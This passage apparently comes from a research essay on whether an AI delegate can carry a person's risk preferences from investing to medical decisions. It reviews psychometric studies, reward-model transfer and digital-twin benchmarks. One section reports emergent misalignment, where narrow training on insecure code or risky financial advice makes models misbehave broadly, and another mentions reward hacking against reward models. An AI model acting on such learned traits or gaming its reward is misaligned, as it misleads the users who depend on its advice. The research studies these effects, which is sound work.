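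Other researchers have found a general attitude to risk underlying the separate ones. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, tasks with real money and reports of everyday behaviour. They extracted a general factor, a single score that captures what the measures have in common. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that this factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance, and seven narrower factors, covering areas such as health, finance and traffic, accounted for the rest. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, their general scores from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.85.

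The 61% is a share of the variation that the factors explain together, which is less than the total variation. If the factors explained half the variation in some measure, the general factor might account for about 30% of that measure's total variation. The DOSPERT results are also compatible with a general factor, since correlations averaging 0.23 allow for some shared variation and a lot that isn't shared.

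A person's general attitude to risk is useful to a delegate if it predicts particular choices. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) had 304 adults complete DOSPERT and then make 120 choices between a few dollars for certain and a gamble, with one choice paid out for real. General attitude to risk predicted these choices better than attitude to investing did (standardised effects of 0.17 and 0.12), and only the general effect was statistically significant. But the two figures are close, and an effect of 0.17 corresponds to only about 3% of the differences between people. Reeck and colleagues also note that an earlier survey by Dohmen and colleagues found the opposite, that questions about a specific domain best predicted behaviour in that domain.

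Asp, Abed and Millroth surveyed 760 people about how often they took everyday risks (*General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, 2026). General willingness to take risks predicted this frequency on its own, but not once the researchers included impulsivity, sensation seeking and attitudes to particular kinds of risk. Attitudes to health and social risks still predicted behaviour, mostly in their own domains. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, which makes the results hard to apply to delegates, because an impulsive person may not want an assistant that copies her impulses.

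### Different preferences or noisy measurement

A weak correlation between domains doesn't prove that people's attitudes differ between them. For example, 100 employees could each have one fixed attitude to risk. In one domain, the risky option is such a bad deal that only the boldest employee takes it. In another, it is such a good deal that only the most cautious employee turns it down. The correlation between their choices would be about 0.01.

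Einav and colleagues therefore took a realistic benchmark from Alcoa's health plans, which changed between 2003 and 2004. The correlation between an employee's choices in those two years was only 0.198. Calculated the same way, the correlations between different kinds of insurance in 2004 ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. An employee's choice of dental or disability insurance was thus about as informative about her health insurance choice as her choice from the previous year's health plans. Even by this standard, the correlation between retirement account and health insurance choices was low, at 0.06.

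When the plans stayed the same, from 2004 to 2005, the correlation between years was 0.85 to 0.9. The researchers put this down to inertia. A delegate could get a high match rate on decisions like these by predicting that its principal will change nothing, without learning anything about her attitude to risk. If many of Judith's 200 investment choices were renewals, her record contains less information than 200 active choices would.

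Random error in the measurements also weakens correlations. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. They sorted the measures into three types:

- propensity measures, in which people rate their own willingness to take risks
- frequency measures, which count risky behaviour such as drinking or speeding
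- behavioural measures, in which people choose between gambles or do a similar task.

They estimated the reliability of each type of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't due to random error. Reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. It varied most among frequency measures, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

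The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17, but correlations for different combinations of domain and type ranged from about −0.2 to about 0.8. They were usually highest when both the domain and the type matched.

A standard formula shows how much of the disagreement random error could cause:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

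If two measures captured exactly the same attitude, their true correlation would be 1 and their observed correlation would equal the square root. Applying the formula to Bagaïni and colleagues' averages gives a rough estimate of the true correlations.

| Pair of measures | Highest correlation the error allows | Average observed | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
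| Two frequency measures | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural measures | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One propensity, one behavioural | 0.39 | about 0.1 or less | about 0.26 or less |

Random error could explain most of the disagreement between behavioural tasks, nearly all of which involve money. It can't explain why people who take one kind of risk in everyday life often don't take another, or why people's descriptions of themselves match their choices so poorly. The propensity figure may also be too high, because some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

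Bagaïni and colleagues also tested whether measurement error was the main reason for low agreement, by checking whether pairs of reliable measures agreed much better than pairs of unreliable ones. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement between pairs. Whether the two measures covered the same domain accounted for 11.2%, and whether they were of the same type accounted for 7.5%.

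A delegate that learns Judith's attitude to risk from a questionnaire, like the ones financial advisers use, may predict her answers to other questionnaires well but her choices badly, even within investing. Predicting her choices from her answers is also a kind of transfer, and on these figures it may be as hard as transfer between domains.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when they face a decision, using whatever the situation brings to mind. If so, Judith may not already have an attitude to surgical risk, as we have assumed so far, and the assistant may have nothing to find until someone describes the operation to her.

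The best-known evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of bets in which one gave a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the bet with the small prize but asked for more money to sell the other bet. A delegate that learned from their choices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from one that learned from their prices.

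Weber and colleagues describe a related problem with measuring attitudes to risk. A researcher can ask people what certain sum would be as good as a given gamble, or what chance of winning would make the gamble as good as a given sum. The two methods should agree for someone with a fixed attitude to risk, but the first method makes people look more cautious about gains and more willing to take risks over losses.

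Some economists, notably Charles Plott, reply that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. On this view, reversals are mistakes that become less common with experience. The Alcoa data offer limited support for this. Among employees who adjusted their retirement investments during the year, the correlation between health insurance and retirement account choices was 0.08, compared with 0.05 among those who didn't. Correlations were also somewhat higher among higher earners and older employees. Einav and colleagues suggest that these groups may make fewer mistakes, but even their correlations were very low. Practice is easier to get in some domains than in others. Judith has had three years to learn how she feels about a falling share price, but she will probably have her thyroid operation at most once.

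Someone who accepts that people construct preferences can still expect some transfer. Reeck and colleagues suggest that a person in an unfamiliar situation may construct a preference partly from her general attitude to risk, in which case that attitude would be most useful where she has the least experience. That would give Judith's assistant some reason to use her investment record for decisions about surgery, provided the record reflects her general attitude to risk and not only her habits with money.

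If someone's preference depends on how the question is worded, so does the match rate. An assistant might predict Judith's answer correctly when she reads that 95% of patients keep their normal voice, but wrongly when she reads that 5% have lasting damage. Neither answer is obviously her real preference, so a test has to present the options as she will see them in the actual decision. A delegate that writes its own summaries for her can influence the preferences it is supposed to follow.

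### How well a delegate could do

Correlations between domains can be turned into match rates. Suppose that half of all people choose the riskier of two options in each domain, and that a delegate simply predicts that anyone on the cautious side in one domain will be on the cautious side in the other. If willingness to take risks follows a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

match rate = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

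The correlations from the Alcoa study would give these results:

| Source and target | Correlation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.77 | 78% |
| Health and drug insurance | 0.55 | 69% |
| Health insurance and short-term disability | 0.29 | 59% |
| Health insurance and retirement account | 0.06 | 52% |

Guessing would give 50%, and a match rate of 90% would require a correlation of about 0.95. These figures apply to a delegate that knows only one decision by each person. A long record of Judith's investment choices would measure her attitude to financial risk more precisely than a single retirement allocation, so her assistant might do better. But more investment choices only reduce the error in measuring that attitude. If attitudes to financial and surgical risk have a true correlation of 0.3, even a perfect measurement of her attitude to financial risk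 would predict only about 60% of evenly balanced choices between treatments.

The match rate would be higher on easy decisions, as it was for the easy lottery pairs. The correlation limits only the part of the match rate that depends on knowing Judith.

Her attitude to risk is also a small part of what she wants. Her refusal to buy tobacco shares is a moral judgement, and no one could have predicted it from knowing exactly how cautious she is. Her votes on executive pay may depend more on what she thinks is fair than on her attitude to risk.

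These are averages over many people, and the limit for one person could be much higher or lower. If Judith is like the 30% of Alcoa employees whose choices fit a single attitude, her investment record and other patients' decisions might together predict her attitude to surgical risk quite well. But her record could be misleading if she is like the extreme sports enthusiasts. The delegate couldn't tell which group she resembles from her 200 investment choices, because they would look the same in either case.

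## How reward models perform on unfamiliar domains

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a reward model on people's comparisons from one dataset and checking its predictions on another. These tests can't measure how well a model of Judith's preferences alone would do, but they are relevant to her delegate if it takes its scoring functions from a reward model.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

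Training starts from an ordinary language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then collect prompts with two answers each and ask people which answer is better. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that people prefer the answer they actually chose, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

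loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))]

Suppose the preferred answer gets a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 38% and the loss 0.97. After each batch of pairs, the program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the average loss. If the difference in this pair grows to 2, its loss falls to 0.13.

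Any feature that helps predict people's choices reduces a reward model's loss, whether or not it is the reason for those choices. To test how this affects reward models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, it is the preferred one 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). A reward model could therefore do well on this data by detecting the phrase, without learning anything useful for other data.

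Similar cues occur naturally. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that answers to maths questions containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times the odds of being preferred as answers without it. For factual questions, section headings predicted preference. For questions about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was a significant predictor.

Length is another unreliable cue. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, compared six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The longer answer was the preferred one in 59% of pairs in one helpfulness dataset but only 34% in one harmlessness dataset.

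A reward model can learn to recognise the category its training cases came from. Wu and Choudhury trained one to find the odd one out in lists such as four fruits and a vegetable. The rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" always works on these lists but is useless on a list of four snacks and a sauce. Across 20 pairs of food categories, accuracy in the new category averaged 32%, compared with 20% for guessing. A model trained on fruits and tested on snacks scored only 9%. Testing on new lists of fruit would not have exposed the problem, because the rule works on those too.

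### From one preference dataset to another

Le and colleagues trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. For the helpfulness datasets, these figures show how often a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B gave the preferred answer the higher reward.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
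| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 79.3% accurate on that dataset and 61.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. Part of the drop arises because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. Even a model trained on it reached only 72.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the HelpSteer3 model retained (61.0 − 50) / (72.6 − 50), or just under half, of the gain over guessing that came from training on Anthropic Helpful itself. The other five transfers retained between 61% and 86%. These shares partly reflect the amount of data, because Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3.

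The datasets differ in several ways, including their prompts and their judges. Prompts in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. People chose the preferred answers in Anthropic Helpful, while GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

Other evidence suggests that some of the loss reflects real differences in people's preferences, so a reward model could learn one group's preferences perfectly and still be wrong about another's. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people in two datasets often favoured answers that validated the user, while people in a third often penalised such answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a preference for politer answers in two datasets but almost none in a third.

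Le and colleagues suspect that training also does some of the damage, by replacing general features of the original language model with ones specific to the source data. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model. The program measures how far the new model's internal activations have moved from the copy's while both process the same answer, and adds a penalty to the loss:

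total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the frozen copy

If λ is too large, the model can't learn the source preferences. If it is zero, nothing holds the model back.

In a harder test of anchoring, a small model learned from the original labels and then labelled new pairs for the larger model. Anchoring raised accuracy in the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about what the larger model achieved without anchoring when it learned from the original labels. Across all 24 transfers, models trained on original labels from another dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the target dataset, and anchored models were 5.5 points less accurate. Anchoring therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to poor labels but left the loss from training on a different dataset almost unchanged. With another language model,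 Qwen3-8B, anchoring reduced accuracy in the HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful transfer from 59.4% to 56.8%.

Another remedy is to give the reward model more detailed information about what people value. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a language model gets high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They found that leading methods for preventing it worked poorly on unfamiliar data. Training the reward model on both comparisons and separate scores for several attributes made it more robust. Judith's assistant might learn more from her ratings of a treatment's risk, burden and benefit than from her overall choice, although the study didn't test individual people's preferences.

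### From Reddit posts to news articles

Developers can also use comparisons to tune a language model so that it writes what people prefer. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested whether the benefits carry over to a new domain. In one experiment, models learned from people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. A language model judge compared each summary with one written by a person. The win rate is how often the judge chose the tuned model's summary.

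Karouzos and colleagues compared methods including direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. GRPO trains a model on its own attempts after a reward model has scored them. The researchers also made synthetic pairs for each domain, using a stronger "teacher" model's summary as the preferred one and the original summary as the rejected one.

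| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| DPO, human preferences on Reddit posts | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO, human preferences on Reddit posts | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DPO, synthetic pairs from Reddit posts | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| DPO, synthetic pairs from news articles | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Tuning added 45 points on Reddit posts and 42 on news articles, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. Most of the fall from 89.9% on Reddit to 58.1% on news existed before tuning, when the gap was already 29 points. GRPO's gap was only 4 points, mainly because it did worse on Reddit posts; its win rate on news was almost the same as DPO's. For a delegate, too, a small gap between domains is no advantage if it comes from poor performance in the source domain.

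The outcome also depended on the language model. Before DPO training, OLMo-3-7B's win rates on Reddit posts and news articles differed by less than 3 points. After one version of the training, it won 91.0% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 60.4% on news articles.

The last two rows of the table give a fairer estimate of transfer, because the same teacher produced both sets of pairs. The share of the gain retained is (62.9 − 16.0) / (78.5 − 16.0), or 75%. Some of that must come from learning to write a competent summary, since the starting model had not previously been trained to follow instructions. A delegate's transfer depends much more on what distinguishes its principal from other people than on general competence of this kind.

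Synthetic target data worked well, and a tenth of it was about as effective as the full set, but models trained on it also picked up the teacher model's style. About 10% of the resulting news summaries used a stock frame beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. If a stronger model invented treatment choices for Judith, her delegate would likewise learn that model's guesses about her.

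In another experiment, models trained on engineering questions performed almost as well on cooking questions, partly because the judge overlooked answers written in the wrong style. For example, one model answered a question about putting vegetables under a roasting turkey mostly in terms of fat, sticking and smoke. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the win rate of the DPO model trained on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. A test of an AI delegate could miss the same kind of error if someone other than the principal judged its answers.

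### When the prompt makes the preference clear

A reward model might do better if the prompt indicated which preferences apply. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers. Language models wrote the answers in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made a different answer the most suitable. For example, one prompt requests a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

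The best of 24 reward models chose the right answer in 70.0% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. On the harder task of picking the best of four answers, the highest score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Zhou and Li rephrased a request without changing the preference, the model that scored best on pairs gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

That model scored 73% on chat and safety prompts, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning, so a developer who tested it only on chat would overestimate its performance elsewhere. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical and coding answers differ less in style, which makes the right choice harder to identify.

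The models tested all have publicly available weights, and stronger commercial models may do better. The prompts and answers were also synthetic and differed in style rather than values. Even so, the results suggest that a written instruction may not solve the transfer problem. Judith could tell her assistant exactly how she feels about surgery, and a reward model that chooses between the assistant's draft recommendations might still give her instruction too little weight.

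### Training a model to ignore the domain

Wu and Choudhury's method, DIAL, tries to prevent a reward model from relying on cues that only work in the source domain. It needs labelled pairs from the source and unlabelled cases from the target, and it repeats three steps:

1. A critic learns to give source and target cases scores that are as different as possible, based on the language model's internal representations of them.
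2. The language model adjusts its representations to make the critic's scores more alike.
3. The reward model learns from the labelled source pairs in the usual way.

If this works, good answers in the source and target domains have similar representations and so get similar rewards. In the odd-one-out test, DIAL raised average accuracy in the new category from 32% to 56%. Wu and Choudhury also tried four more realistic transfers. The first three rows below show accuracy, and the last shows the rank correlation with human scores.

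| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal rewrites to original internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.86 |

Across languages, DIAL did as well as training on labelled pairs in the target language. For essays, it closed only about a seventh of the gap.

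The translation test favoured DIAL because Wu and Choudhury translated the posts by machine and kept the original readers' preferences as the right answers, which ruled out a preference shift. The formal rewrites also kept those preferences, and the ten examples came from the same dataset as the target cases. Only the essay test used separately scored material, so it is the closest of the four tests to Judith's situation.

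DIAL can't repair a preference shift, because it trains without the principal's choices in the target domain. Suppose again that Judith gives risk twice as much weight in health as in investing. If a fund and a treatment have the same gain and risk, and DIAL represents them identically, it must also give them the same reward, so it would apply her investment weight to treatments. To use a different weight for health, the model needs a representation that shows which decisions are about health, and DIAL tries to remove that information.

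It can also align the domains incorrectly. Wu and Choudhury describe a case where the source lists contain mostly fruit with one vegetable and the target lists contain mostly vegetables with one fruit. The model could match fruits with vegetables, as intended, and still learn "not fruit", a rule that is always right in the source domain and always wrong in the target domain.

### Traits that spread beyond their training

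Reward models often lose accuracy in new domains, but traits a language model learns in one domain can spread to unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Other narrow training has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0% to 40.7%.

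One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model can already play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing this activity made the original model misaligned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Misalignment does not always spread, however. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on bad financial, medical or sports advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned in general, at a rate of 18%.

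Harmless preferences can spread as well. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained the language model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories about people helping others, either with spreadsheets or with emotional problems. The helpers never said which kind of work they preferred, but the narration hinted at it through their body language. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and emotional support. It chose the spreadsheet task 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories in which the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike them.

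The stories about liking spreadsheets also made the model more likely to choose logic puzzles over finding comforting books or films, a choice that never appeared in training. It chose the puzzles 61% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral stories. The stories about disliking spreadsheets had a much smaller effect, lowering that rate to 32%.

None of these experiments measured whether the model knew what another person wanted. A model that comes to like logic puzzles because it learned to like spreadsheets has a consistent taste of its own, but a principal who enjoys spreadsheets may find Sudoku tedious. A developer could train a model on Judith's investment choices and find that it had also become cautious about surgery, travel and food. This would show that the training had spread, but it wouldn't be evidence that Judith was cautious in those areas, because the model would behave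 the same way if she wasn't.

Consistency between domains is therefore a poor test of a delegate. Advice that always sounds like the same careful person may mislead Judith into thinking the assistant understands her.

Traits that spread between domains could also affect a delegate that only reads its principal's data in a prompt. If the provider retrained the underlying model on financial advice or stories unrelated to Judith, the model's default attitude to medical risk might change, and so might the delegate's advice about her thyroid.

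## Tests of whether a model of one person carries over to new subjects

Reward models learn what people in general prefer, but Judith's assistant has to predict what she prefers. Researchers can test whether a language model can predict one person's views across subjects by giving it that person's statements about one subject and having it predict their answers about another. Li and colleagues ran this test on two language models as an additional check in HugAgent, their benchmark of how well language models predict a particular person's beliefs.

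### Views on healthcare, cameras and housing

The researchers recruited more than 120 people online and kept the 54 who passed quality checks. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras in public places, and upzoning (allowing taller apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses). Participants filled in questionnaires, and a chatbot interviewed them and followed up on the reasons they gave.

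The language model then had to infer the person's beliefs, such as whether they think more reliable technology would increase or reduce support for cameras, and predict their responses to new scenarios, such as a rule that the authorities may keep footage for only two days. Participants had rated their support in each scenario from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the 10-point scale or one point on the 5-point scale, so random answers were right 43% of the time.

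| Basis of the prediction | Beliefs, GPT-4o | Beliefs, Qwen2.5-32B | Scenarios, GPT-4o | Scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 51.9% | 51.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Majority answer | 65.8% | 65.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Someone else's interview, same subject | 54.5% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Own interview, different subject | 58.6% | 55.8% | 44.6% | 33.1% |
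| Own interview, same subject | 74.7% | 77.2% | 63.1% | 59.0% |
| Own answers, repeated two weeks later | 84.8% | 84.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

With GPT-4o, an interview about a different subject raised accuracy on beliefs from 58.49% with demographics alone to 58.56%, while an interview about the subject being tested raised it by 16 points. The interview about a different subject therefore retained about 0.4% of the gain. On scenarios, accuracy was 39.83% with demographics alone, 44.64% with an interview about a different subject and 63.11% with one about the subject being tested, so the share retained was 21%. The demographics already include facts such as age, income and housing, so these shares measure what the interview adds to them.

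The gap between 0.4% and 21% probably means little, because the pattern reverses for Qwen2.5, whose shares are 18% for beliefs and 4% for scenarios.

Other people's answers on the subject being tested were more useful for predicting a participant's answers than the participant's own interview on a different subject. Predicting the majority answer for everyone would have beaten GPT-4o with the different-subject interview by 7 points for beliefs and nearly 14 for scenarios. A provider with many users could work out the majority answer in a new domain before learning anything about Judith's views there. Qwen2.5 also did better with a stranger's interview on the tested subject than with the participant's own interview on a different one, although GPT-4o did not.

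Given just five questions and answers about the relevant subject, GPT-4o inferred beliefs with 71.7% accuracy. Those five produced about four-fifths of the accuracy gain that the whole interview did.

### Some subjects are closer than others

Li and colleagues tested three pairs of subjects, and the averages hide large differences between them. Their figures imply these shares of gain retained:

| Interview subject and predicted subject | Beliefs, GPT-4o | Beliefs, Qwen2.5-32B | Scenarios, GPT-4o | Scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B |
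|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare to cameras | −82% | −31% | 8% | 44% |
| Cameras to housing | 49% | 36% | 21% | −9% |
| Housing to healthcare | −28% | 30% | 27% | −20% |

With both models, the interview about cameras predicted beliefs about housing fairly well. The interview about healthcare predicted beliefs about cameras less accurately than demographics alone did. For scenarios, the two models' shares have opposite signs for two of the three pairs.

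One participant's interviews suggest why opinions on cameras and housing might be related. This person opposed new apartment buildings out of a belief that cheaper housing would bring crime, and supported cameras because they prevent crime. Someone who had read only the housing interview could have guessed the participant's opinion on cameras.

They could also have guessed wrong. The same participant wanted the government to be less involved in housing and disliked government-run healthcare, but was happy for the police to use cameras. A delegate that had picked up this person's distrust of government would predict opposition to cameras, while one that had picked up the fear of crime would predict support. The participant held both attitudes, and the interview about housing doesn't show which would matter more for cameras. Similarly, Judith's record shows that she avoids tobacco shares and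 dislikes giving up returns, but neither fact shows how she would vote on a climate proposal that might cost shareholders money.

Li and colleagues also give separate results for four participants, and transfer looks much better for them.

| Participant | Number of belief questions | Share of gain retained, beliefs | Share of gain retained, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40% | 55% |
| 2 | 13 | 100% | 85% |
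| 3 | 5 | 100% | 21% |
| 4 | 7 | 78% | 0% |

They call these participants representative and argue that people's values show up in everything they talk about, so one long conversation should help with related subjects. But the four were unusually hard to predict from their demographics. Given only that information, GPT-4o got an average of 36% of their belief questions right, compared with 58% for the whole sample. That is worse than guessing, so these people must often have held views that their demographics didn't suggest. Almost anything they said about themselves, on any subject, could have corrected the stereotype. An interview from another domain may therefore help most with people who are unlike others of their age and background, but four people and 34 belief questions are very weak evidence for this.

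The whole study is also small, with 356 belief questions, or between six and seven per person. When Li and colleagues estimated how much their results depended on who happened to take part, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's same-subject accuracy on beliefs ran from 69% to 80%. If the different-subject figure is about as uncertain, the data probably can't distinguish a share of zero from a share of a quarter.

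GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are also old models, and Li and colleagues didn't run the different-subject test on newer ones. In the same-subject test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1 point more accurate than GPT-4o on beliefs and 5 points more accurate on scenarios. We can't infer much about transfer from these differences, because a model could get better at using indirect evidence without getting much better at using direct evidence.

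Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic instead of reasoning consistently about a person. Their data are equally compatible with people's views on healthcare containing little information about their views on cameras, in which case no method could have done well. The retest figures only show that people give consistent answers when asked the same question twice, so they don't settle which explanation is right. That would require a measure of how much a good predictor could learn from the source data about a person's views on the new subject.

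### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues provide such a measure. Their digital twins are based on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 US adults each answered more than 500 questions over roughly two and a half hours. 279 questions are about personality and 85 test cognitive abilities. The others cover economic preferences, prices, demographics and well-known experiments on biases in judgement.

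The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered topics including privacy, luxury goods, fake news, hiring algorithms and donations to political parties. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and took the same studies on that person's behalf. The researchers had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Few of these outcomes were closely related to the original questions, so this is a demanding test of transfer.

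The full set of answers barely improved the twins' average accuracy (0.748, against 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts). It helped more with telling people apart, raising the average correlation between twins and people from 0.145 with demographics only to 0.197.

On evenly balanced questions with two options, and with the same assumptions as in the insurance example, the correlations of 0.145 and 0.197 correspond to match rates of 54.6% and 56.3%. Nearly 500 extra answers about a person would therefore raise the match rate by less than 2 percentage points.

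The twins did worse than average on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Both results are bad signs for a delegate that votes on executive pay and climate reporting. The twins did better on questions about cognitive skills, personality and conflict between people, possibly because these were closer to the source data, where most questions were about personality or cognitive ability.

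To test how much could be predicted from the 500 answers, Peng and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. For each outcome, they trained it on some participants' earlier answers and their responses in the new study, then used it to predict everyone else's responses. This gave XGBoost an advantage over the twins, which made their predictions without access to anyone's answers to the new question.

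XGBoost's average correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the data. Someone's personality scores and answers to pricing questions are weak predictors of whether they would share a particular article, and the language model was already using a fair amount of the relevant information they do contain.

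This isn't a strict upper limit, because a better method or a larger sample might find patterns that XGBoost missed. Many of the outcomes are also single answers that people might not repeat exactly, which lowers the correlation any predictor can reach. Still, the result makes the pessimistic reading of HugAgent more plausible. Better models alone may not fix transfer if the source domain provides little information about the target.

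Peng and colleagues also tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.232. Newer models so far haven't made much difference to this kind of prediction, although the study doesn't cover models released during 2026.

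### What fills the gap when the data run out

The language model does add errors of its own. On a 0-to-1 scale, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the real people, but by only 0.175 from the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no personal data and 0.132 from those it gave when given only demographics. The twins also varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In an unfamiliar domain, a delegate that works this way would treat Judith largely as a typical 61-year-old woman with her education and politics.

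Some of the errors also went in a consistent direction. The twins accepted hiring algorithms more readily than the participants did, saw targeted advertising as less of a privacy intrusion, and favored government regulation of fees more strongly. Thousands of delegates with the same bias could change the result of a ballot, and a match rate calculated one person at a time doesn't reveal such a bias.

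Twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. A provider that tested mostly on such customers would overestimate how well transfer works for everyone else.

Many people stick with a preselected option, a tendency called the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result from its training data. A test of transfer that uses published questions could therefore measure the model's memory of the literature instead of its knowledge of the principal.

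### Better results on nearby questions

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report much better predictions in *Synthetic Personalities*. They made digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that asked each person more than 900 questions in 2023. They held back 183 questions and had three open-weight language models predict the answers from the rest. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the average in the mega-study. On evenly balanced questions, this would give a match rate of about 70%.

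The most likely reason is that the new questions were close to the old ones, since all of them came from the same survey, which covers employment, family, household equipment and how people spend their time. A model can probably infer a good deal about someone's working hours and income from their answers about their job. Many of the answers are also facts about a person's life, which a model can often work out from other facts without knowing what the person wants. So this is good evidence that a language model can fill gaps in a broad record, but it doesn't test transfer to a new domain. It is more like the same-subject row in HugAgent.

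Even here, extra data became less useful. Kinzinger and Hartmann added questions to the prompt in order of how varied people's answers were, and most of the benefit came from the first three-quarters of the questions.

Comparing accuracy between studies is almost useless for measuring transfer, because random answers score differently on different sets of questions. The best accuracy in these results was 78.8%, only 4 points above the mega-study's 74.8%, although the correlations were very different. In an earlier test of Twin-2K-500, accuracy was lower, at about 72%, even though the test used questions held back from the original dataset, which should be easier to predict than new studies.

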